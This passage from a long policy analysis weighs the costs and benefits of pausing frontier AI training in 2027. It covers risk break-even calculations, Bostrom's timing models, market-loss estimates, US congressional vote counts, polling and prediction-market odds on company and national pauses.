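Whether a pause helps depends on who would overtake the developers that paused and how much more dangerous their AI would be. Suppose an American pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, but has a 10% chance of putting another developer in front whose AI is 5 points more likely to cause one. The chance of being overtaken adds 0.5 points of risk, so the pause increases the overall risk. If that chance is 5%, it adds only 0.25 points and the pause helps slightly. The same calculation applies if the other developer is a careless American company.

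Lifland would accept that gamble for a limited time. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. thezvi thinks that the United States has a bigger lead than Amodei acknowledges and could manage the Chinese threat. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, since the answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

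Trying to preserve America's lead over China may make a joint pause harder to get. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants domestic rules combined with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures would give American developers more time to slow down safely. But the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". If the Chinese government believed this, it would have little reason to stop its own developers.

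The technical case for an international pause on very large training runs is fairly strong, because inspectors could detect most such runs. A national pause of more than a few months is much harder to defend unless China soon joins it.

### Delayed medicine

The most important drawback of a pause is that it would delay the benefits of safe AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Bostrom notes that roughly 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If superintelligence would save most of them, delaying it by a year would mean tens of millions more deaths.

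A pause in 2027 would probably cause far fewer deaths. People could keep using existing models for drug discovery, and governments could exempt specialised medical systems. New treatments also need clinical trials, factories and clinics, and a more capable model speeds up only some of this. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, for much the same reasons. The deaths would come years after the pause, as a result of delayed cures.

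### Lost investment and falling markets

An investor has modelled a two-year international pause that starts in 2028 and cuts spending on AI training by 90%. In the model, the S&P 500 falls 27.8% at once and is still 17.6% lower a year later, a loss of about $12.7 trillion. Frontier developers lose 69% of their value at first, chip companies 56% and the largest cloud companies 34%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost completely within a year.

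The initial fall in the index ranges from about 19% to 36%, depending on how much the economy relies on AI and how much of AI's value requires new frontier models. A four-year pause lowers the index by 29.6%, only slightly more than the 27.5% for a one-year pause.

These figures depend on the investor's assumption that, without a pause, the market would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, when AI companies would earn about $200 trillion, more than the whole world economy produces today. If investors expected less from AI, they would lose less from a pause. A fall in share prices is also different from a loss of goods and services, because much of the fall reflects lower expectations of future profit. Still, the model supports Trump's objection to the cost of strict rules, and a crash on this scale would hurt many people who own no AI shares.

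A six-week delay at one company would have nothing like these effects.

### Who would control the pause?

A pause gives somebody the power to decide who may build advanced AI. The Blaze shares the worry about regulatory capture and adds that an international regime might impose foreign limits on what AI systems may say. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* notes that it would be convenient for Anthropic if its competitors stopped while its own revenue kept coming in.

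The Tribune supports slowing down but not industry control of the process, because it thinks companies shouldn't be alone in deciding how much risk society accepts. Bostrom worries that a national pause with a military exemption would move AI work into secret programmes with less democratic oversight, and could make a coup easier. He also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce a global ban might drift towards totalitarian control.

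Supporters can answer that an unrestricted race also concentrates power, because a company or government that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate everyone else. A pause can also have limits that a race lacks, such as a fixed end date, a court that hears appeals and no secret military exemption. Those in charge of a global ban with no end date would pose a much greater danger than those in charge of a six-month halt that a few auditors can check.

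### A break-even calculation

The five premises come together in a simple comparison. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of the world's annual deaths, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by

6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

Lowering the risk from 5% to 4.9% would be enough. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

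| Change to the example | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 points |
| The delay costs 62 million lives, as many as die in a year from all causes | 0.78 points |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 0.75 points |
| The year has only a one-in-four chance of producing useful safety work | 0.3 points when it does |
| The $12.7 trillion market loss also counts, at $10 million a life | 0.09 points |
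| The same loss counts at $1 million a life | 0.23 points |
| Extinction also prevents 800 billion future lives, which count equally | 0.0007 points |

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths favours the pause. If people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived another 10 years, while victims of a catastrophe would lose 40 on average, the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify the pause falls from 0.075 to 0.019 points. If safe AI would have let both groups live for centuries, the required reduction returns to about 0.075 points.

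Whether a delay is in someone's interest depends partly on their age. For somebody who cares only about their own survival, and whom a safe superintelligence would certainly save, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces their risk of being killed by AI by more than roughly their chance of dying that year. That chance is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and around 5% for an 80-year-old. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would shorten the delay.

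Bostrom's basic model compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 more years on average. If it cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. But the model compares launching now only with never launching, so it can't show whether a pause would be better than either. It also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this.

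### How long would be worth waiting?

A second model from Bostrom lets the risk fall while people wait. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe at the start, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

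| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages are shares of the remaining risk. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished.

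Bostrom's preference for short delays depends heavily on a simplification that greatly overstates mortality. His model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die each year. The true figure is about 0.8%, or 62 million. With the true rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The exact answer would be a little lower, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

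Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Reluctance to gamble with one's life also lengthens the best delay.

Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object more to its values than to its mathematics. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström considers the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the paper's online discussion expected people to use it as a vague case for acceleration, despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse the paper's moral stance, which counts only people who already exist. He had set aside a planned analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk.

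Counting future generations usually favours waiting much longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk from AI with the risk of extinction from other causes. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1% of its current value. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile for about 29 years. But Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish decision-makers who want to survive would accept higher risks than that.

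Future generations would also lose if a pause never ended. Bostrom warns that each new set of leaders might find a reason to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If a pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban would destroy half the value of humanity's future, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is nearly seven times as much as in the first example.

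## Votes, vetoes and public opinion in 2027

The United States could adopt a national pause in 2027 only if President Trump agreed to one, or if enough Republicans joined the Democrats to override his veto. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They can pass a pause in the House without Republican votes, but not in the Senate.

### Counting the votes

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). Runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December will settle the other two. Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, which Republicans had controlled by 53 to 47. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when House members are expected to elect Hakeem Jeffries of New York as speaker, according to *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least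 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, the number needed to end debate. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each house pass it again. The table covers the case where every member votes and every Democrat is in favour.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
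| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An override would need the votes of a quarter of Republican senators but only about a sixth of House Republicans. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If 20 Democratic representatives and three Democratic senators opposed a pause, an override would need 50 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators.

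Trump could veto a bill even if Democrats got around the Senate's 60-vote requirement. They could abolish the requirement with a simple majority. Certain budget bills are already exempt from it, so Democrats might also be able to tax very large training runs with 51 votes.

A better route is to attach the measure to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties want to use this year's defence bill to restrict exports of AI chips. But many Republicans already support chip controls, and few have spoken in favour of halting American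 training.

### What Trump has said and done

In mid-September, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). That month he also told Nvidia's chief executive, in a phone call played to a conference audience, that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*).

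Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

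On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Clayton's job includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*), which could in principle cover an emergency halt. However, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests a different purpose. The force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

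Trump's tone has softened since the elections. The week of the vote, he was still "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and called leaders who turned it down foolish. A few days later he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was open to working with Democrats on them, but he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He has also become more willing to deal with China. On the day of the Accord he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*), but seven weeks later he announced joint guardrails with Xi in Shenzhen.

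The Accord has also become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that officials and signatories agreed on at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have reviewed its compliance.

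None of this would stop a training run, but the auditors could make an emergency halt more likely by finding a danger that the government would otherwise miss. Trump's administration forced Fable 5 offline in June, which showed that it will act against a single company when officials see a security threat. Trump therefore seems more likely to order a short halt himself than to sign a law that lets an agency order one.

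### What Democrats plan to do

Democratic leaders have promised AI legislation but not a pause. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. His spokeswoman said they are working on "comprehensive" legislation about the risks to national security, workers and consumers, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* lists the measures Democrats were preparing in November: protection against higher electricity costs, independent safety assessments of advanced models, and rules on when companies are liable for harm.

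AI also competes with other priorities. The party's plan for its first 100 days centres on the cost of living and investigations of the administration, with early votes on Medicaid and health insurance subsidies. Investigations of AI companies may come sooner than laws, because a committee can issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or Trump's signature. An investigation could uncover an incident that makes a stronger law possible.

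Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee on AI, so that one group of senators would handle the subject. His priorities are outside evaluation of models, national security and holding companies accountable. Chris Van Hollen, who lost the leadership vote to Schumer, supported a joint committee of both houses, and Schumer has not taken a position. In October, Jeffries had not ruled out a similar panel in the House, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their powers. A select committee could speed up legislation if it could write bills, but if it could only hold hearings, the existing committees would still decide what reached a vote.

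Support for testing AI is much broader than support for halting it:

| Who | Testing or audits | Halting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Voluntary audits under the Accord | Opposes a slowdown |
| Schumer | Promises "comprehensive" legislation | No public commitment |
| Hickenlooper | Wants outside evaluation | Not among his stated priorities |
| Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democrats' caucus | Drafting a testing and audit bill | Would let Homeland Security order a shutdown |
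| Sanders and Casar | Federal approval before deployment | Want an immediate pause |

Lieu, who now helps set the House's agenda, told reporters in November that his kill switch bill could pass before the old Congress ends. Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject any federal law that stopped states from passing stricter rules.

### Republicans who might join

The Republicans most open to restrictions have mostly supported testing and emergency powers. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-wrote the kill switch bill and will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. Celeste Maloy of Utah co-wrote the SAFE AI Act with two others, and it would allow emergency halts. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed in 2025 that developers put advanced models through a federal evaluation before deploying them. An override would take 41 Republicans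 across the two houses, and these are only three.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a longtime opponent of AI regulation, hopes the parties can agree on "catastrophic risk". Such an agreement could be enough to produce the four votes needed for a testing law. Representative Jay Obernolte of California wants the House to pass the AI bill he wrote with Lori Trahan before Democrats take control of the chamber. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The money would help CAISI hire the staff needed to use any later power to halt training.

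Senate Republicans defied the AI industry in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. But senators could have voted that way to protect state laws on deepfakes or child safety, so the vote is weak evidence of support for a national pause.

### What voters want

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. The subject matters to these voters, but the poll doesn't show what they want done, because a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction.

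The main older surveys on slowing or stopping development come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation; the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation; Gallup, working with a think tank concerned with American competitiveness; and the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 open letter.

| Survey | Sample | Choice offered, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
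| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe |
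| AI Policy Institute, summer 2024 | About 1,000 people | Restrict powerful AI everywhere, or build it fast to outpace China | 50% restrict, 23% outpace China |

Support seems to be lower for pausing than for slowing down, though the surveys differ in too many ways to compare exactly. Wording alone has some effect. YouGov polls in spring 2023 found 58% to 61% in favour of a six-month pause, and Rethink Priorities attributed its own lower figure partly to a more neutral question. The 64% for superhuman AI includes people who would allow development once it had been proved safe, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

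Mentioning China also appears to reduce support for restrictions, but respondents still favored them by two to one. Gallup's result is probably the most persuasive, since its partner had no obvious interest in showing that Americans want slower AI.

All five surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have increased support for a pause. But support might be lower if the questions mentioned delayed medicines or falling share prices. Global stocks fell to an 18-month low after the midterms amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*, and Trump blamed the Democrats. He would surely blame them again if Congress debated a pause.

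### Money on both sides

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections through super PACs, groups that can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, opposes state AI rules and supports candidates friendly to the industry. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that it had raised over $100 million by late 2025. Meta had also started its own super PACs by then. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

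These figures date from before the main campaign, so the final totals were probably higher. Even so, $100 million would pay for only about two days of computing for the million-chip training run described earlier. The companies could easily spend much more if Congress seriously considered halting such a run.

AI regulation was still a campaign issue despite the spending. The Daily Beast reports that Democrats in Nevada, Texas and Ohio won partly by promising to regulate AI and opposing data centres. But voters were angrier about prices and the war with Iran, so new members of Congress can't be sure that voters wanted a stricter AI law. Neither side is clearly spending to support a pause. Public First Action and Anthropic want safeguards, while Brockman now says he wants limits on superintelligence.

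### How quickly Congress acts after a disaster

In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in September that a significant AI safety law was unlikely before a major incident. The midterms have improved the chances of a testing law, but a pause would probably still require such an incident. Past disasters give some idea of how long a pause would take to follow.

| Disaster | What officials halted | What Congress did |
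|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects, in the news from July 1962 | Nothing, as regulators had not yet approved the drug for sale | Passed a stricter drug law within three months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | New reactor operating licences, for almost a year | Held hearings while the regulator changed its rules |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Civilian flights, the same day | Passed the Patriot Act in 45 days |
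| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | Deep-water drilling, after five weeks | Passed no comprehensive drilling safety law |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Nothing | A bill on background checks failed in the Senate with 54 votes |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Flights of the aircraft, after three days | Reformed aircraft certification after 21 months |

Regulators acted within days or weeks when they already had the power to halt something. Congress usually took much longer. It moved fastest in 1962 and 2001, when the president wanted a law, although in 1962 a drug bill had already been before the Senate for more than a year. The Sandy Hook vote is a warning for supporters of a pause, because Democrats held 55 Senate seats and still fell six votes short.

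A quick response to an AI disaster would be difficult because no American regulator clearly has the power to stop a model's training, though draft laws already exist. If a disaster in the summer of 2027 killed many people and Trump wanted to act, Congress could move as quickly as it did in 1962 and pass an emergency power before the end of the year. The Hugging Face break-in was far too small to prompt such a response, and the kill switch bill that followed it was still in committee four months later.

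### Dates that could change the odds

| Date | Decision or deadline | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | The new Congress meets | Sponsors must reintroduce their bills, and the House decides on its committees |
| January | Anthropic starts or postpones its training run | A second delay would put pressure on other companies |
| 31 January | The Accord's deadline for minimum standards | A company that misses it would strengthen the case for a law |
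| About 1 February | The Super Intelligence Force's report, if the 120 days began on 4 October | It could recommend binding rules or reject them |
| Mid-April | The Democrats' first 100 days end | By then it should be clear whether an AI bill is a priority |
| June | The Geneva summit | Governments could open talks on joint limits |
| 30 September | Federal funding runs out | Congress could attach AI provisions to a spending bill |
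| December | Congress usually finishes the defence bill | It is the last good chance to pass a measure Trump dislikes |

The defence bill is the best vehicle for a measure that Trump opposes, but it would become law late in 2027. Even if Congress included a power to halt training and overrode his veto, an agency would have only days or weeks to use that power before 2028.

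## What forecasters and markets expect

Forecasting sites posted questions about whether AI companies would pause long before any company did. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 10%. Metaculus combines predictions made without money, and Manifold uses play money. Their questions about a pause have deadlines from the end of 2024 to 1 January 2027, so an estimate for 2027 has to be based on old forecasts and what has happened since.

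| Kind | Question, in brief | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Will a leading lab pause all training runs above some size before 2026? (Metaculus) | 2.5% in mid-2025, 0.1% that October |
| Company | Will a leading lab pause any AI research, training or development before 2027? (Kalshi) | 10% to 13% in June 2026 |
| Company | Will a very large technology company pause or limit AI development before 2027? (Manifold) | 25% |
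| Company | Will Anthropic pause AI training by the end of October 2026? (Polymarket) | 40% on 10 October |
| Coordinated | Will three or more labs jointly promise to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026? (Metaculus) | 10% in mid-2025 |
| National | Will a law regulating AI pass by 1 January 2027? (Kalshi) | 32% in March 2026 |
| None (access only) | Will the US government remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026? (Polymarket) | 31% in July 2026 |

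### Company pauses

The strictest question had the lowest forecast. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%, with a typical range of 1% to 5%. By October 2025 the forecast was 0.1%, the lowest the site accepts. Part of the fall came from having less time left, which would have cut 2.5% to a little over 1% if a pause had been equally likely in every month. The rest presumably came from the lack of any sign of a pause.

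The question would have settled Yes if OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic had announced a pause on all its training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons. Under the rules, reproduced in *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, "the length of the pause does not matter", so a one-day halt would have counted. A copy of the question on Manifold stood at 4% in early 2025.

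Sceptical forecasters had done well until then. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked 52 forecasters whether companies would pause models before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract is much looser. It pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or on "any other AI research", for safety reasons. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) showed it at 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% five days later. With about seven months left in 2026, these prices would imply a 17% to 22% chance over a full year at the same monthly rate.

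OpenAI paused some of its RL training two months later. That doesn't prove the price was wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But one trader had complained in January that companies "routinely pause development", according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. If he was right, the contract should have been worth close to a dollar all along. The low price suggests that traders expected Kalshi to require a formal announcement, although the terms don't mention one.

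Kalshi's documents also differ on what counts as proof. The full terms list the four companies' releases as sources alongside The New York Times, while the short summary that traders see lists only the Times. A company's blog post would be enough under the full terms, but a trader relying on the summary might wait for a Times article.

The table applies the wording of three questions to the four company pauses of 2026. The Metaculus question had closed by then, so its column is hypothetical.

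| Pause | Metaculus: all runs above a certain size | Kalshi: any training, development or research | Manifold: a pause or limit at a very large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Probably not, because pretraining continued | Yes | Only if a private company's valuation counts |
| Anthropic, August | No, because it covered only some RL environments | Yes | Only if a private company's valuation counts |
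| OpenAI, September | Probably yes | Yes | Only if a private company's valuation counts |
| Anthropic, November | Arguable, because it delayed one run | Probably yes | Yes |

Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts only companies with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. The company must give safety as its main reason, but delaying a product release is enough. When Amodei explained the pretraining delay on 30 November, Anthropic was already a listed company worth far more than $100 billion. The market's 25% probability, apparently set by three traders, was much too low given what happened.

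Another pause by a company in 2027 is very likely, judging by the record of 2026, if short and partial pauses count. Four began in about four months. If pauses occurred at random at only a sixth of that rate, or one every six months on average, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. Three of the four followed the same summer's break-ins, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated pauses would be. The calculation also doesn't apply to pauses of three months or more, because none of the four had lasted that long by early December.

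### Did Anthropic pause in October?

24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported on a Polymarket post from 10 October. The article argued that investors couldn't ignore the 40% figure because traders had real money at risk. The price deserves more weight the more money traders had at risk, but the post gave only the price.

The traders also didn't know that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, because the company didn't announce this until 23 October. Anyone who bought the Anthropic contract on 10 October could reasonably have believed that Anthropic's main rival was still paused.

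The question became hard to answer on 26 October, when Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its share filing. Traders with Yes contracts could argue that the company had announced a pause before the deadline, while those with No contracts could reply that no training had stopped by 31 October and that the run wasn't due to start until November.

News reports described Anthropic's decision both as a pause in training and as a postponed start. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) uses the first description in its headline and the second in its opening sentence. The No side has the better case on timing, but a contract that depended on the company's announcement could reasonably have resolved Yes.

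A large market can have the same problem. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote by holders of a crypto token, while Kalshi's own staff decide them. Traders therefore have to predict how the judges will interpret the rules as well as what will happen.

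A clearer contract for 2027 might resolve yes if a named company stopped all pretraining runs above 10^27 FLOP for at least 90 days, for stated safety reasons. Not starting a scheduled run would count as stopping, and confirmation from an evaluator embedded at the company would count as evidence.

### Why the prices can mislead

Very little money has gone into some of these markets. ClearMarket found that traders had exchanged $4 on Kalshi's pause contract in the previous 24 hours and about $5,000 since it opened in December 2024. Kalshi's page had shown a volume of $27,258 in February, perhaps because it counted each contract at its potential $1 payout instead of the 10 or 20 cents traders had paid. By comparison, CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that by 28 October traders had staked $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's share sale.

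In a thin market, mistakes can last because correcting them earns little. Someone who thought the true chance of a pause was 30% could expect to triple their money by buying contracts at 10 cents. But if only a few dollars' worth were on sale at that price, the profit would hardly justify an hour spent reading the rules. A person with a few hundred dollars and a strong opinion could also move the price a long way.

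Kalshi bars employees of the four AI companies, and anyone with important non-public information, from trading the pause contract. This is fair to other traders, but it makes the price less informative. Anthropic's staff would have known about the pretraining delay before the public did, and a price that reflected their knowledge would have been a much better forecast.

Prediction market prices tend to overstate the chance of unlikely events when the deadline is far off. Suppose the true chance of a pause within a year is 1%. A No contract will pay 99 cents on average at the end of the year. A trader who could earn 4% interest elsewhere would pay no more than 0.99 / 1.04, or about 95 cents, for it today. The Yes price could therefore stay near 5 cents, five times the true probability, without giving such traders a reason to buy No. An exchange that pays interest on open positions removes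 most of this gap.

Evidence from elections points the other way. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis of Kalshi's odds for 645 primaries, taken the day before each vote. In the competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than their prices implied. If pause contracts had the same bias, a price of 10% would mean a true chance of about 13%. But the analysis came from a campaign group, and traders have much more evidence about a primary the day before the vote than about a company's training plans months ahead.

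A contract's wording affects its price more than any of these distortions. In December 2026, a contract that would resolve yes on any safety halt in 2027 should trade near 100%, while one that required 90 days without frontier pretraining might be fairly priced below 10%.

### Joint promises, laws and treaties

Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier labs would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. In October 2025, they gave a 22% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would promise before 2027 to limit their AI systems' autonomy. Companies could keep either promise without stopping a training run, so a coordinated pause was less likely than these figures suggest. The September pledges on evaluators and pacing have since made joint statements more plausible.

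For national law, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a Kalshi contract at 32% in March 2026. It pays if a bill becomes law by 1 January 2027 and restricts products that use large language models in at least one of these ways:

- It forbids their creation.
- It limits how developers train them, for instance by restricting the data or the number of parameters.
- It prevents certain uses, such as dealing with customers.
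- It restricts Americans' use of foreign products, or the sale of American ones abroad.

A law that stopped chatbots from giving medical advice would probably count, as would a copyright law that kept certain books out of training data. A statutory pause would count too, but most of the 32% probably reflected the chance of milder laws. The price predates the summer's break-ins and the Democratic victory in November.

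Some measures that supporters of a pause might want would not meet the contract's terms. A presidential order to stop training would not count because the contract requires a bill, and a moratorium on data centres would not count because it would restrict buildings rather than AI products. The chip controls that leaders of both parties want in this year's defence bill probably wouldn't count either, because the contract's export rule covers AI software and businesses, not the hardware they use.

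Traders thought the government was more likely to target Anthropic again than any other developer. Orrery's *The market moved* gives a 31% chance, with $10,400 traded, that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. A similar contract covering any major model was at 44% in early July. If both prices were accurate, there was about a 70% chance that the next model the government removed would be Anthropic's. But both markets were small, and removing a model from public use doesn't stop its developer from training a successor.

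The most detailed early work on an international pause is a scenario from a workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran in spring 2023. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part over two days, and on average five or six of them answered each question. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new evidence could easily have changed them.

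One group imagined a pause that lasted until 2030. In its scenario, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. A terrorist cell then uses a model of similar ability to blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing genuine material with fakes. Resignations and an assassination follow, and the United States leads a push for a global treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. China resists at first, but agrees in exchange for access to AI chips.

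The group was nearly right about GPT-5, which OpenAI announced in August 2025. It was much less accurate about China, which it imagined to be at least five years behind the best American models. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months, so China would now give up more by stopping and has less need of American chips. The treaty's limit is about eight times the illustrative figure for GPT-6 Astra, so it would have allowed that model but stopped a run ten times as large.

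The workshop's median forecasts also put the chance of more than ten developers being near the frontier in 2030 at 51% or 68%, apparently depending on government policy on hardware. More developers would make a pause harder to negotiate and verify.

### A national pause in 2027, step by step

Another way to estimate the chance of a national pause is to multiply the probabilities of the steps it requires. A pause by statute requires the House and Senate to pass a bill, Trump to sign it or Congress to override his veto, and the law to stop a training run before the year ends. The values in the table are illustrative, and each assumes that the previous step has succeeded. A major disaster here means that AI kills many people or cripples critical infrastructure by midsummer.

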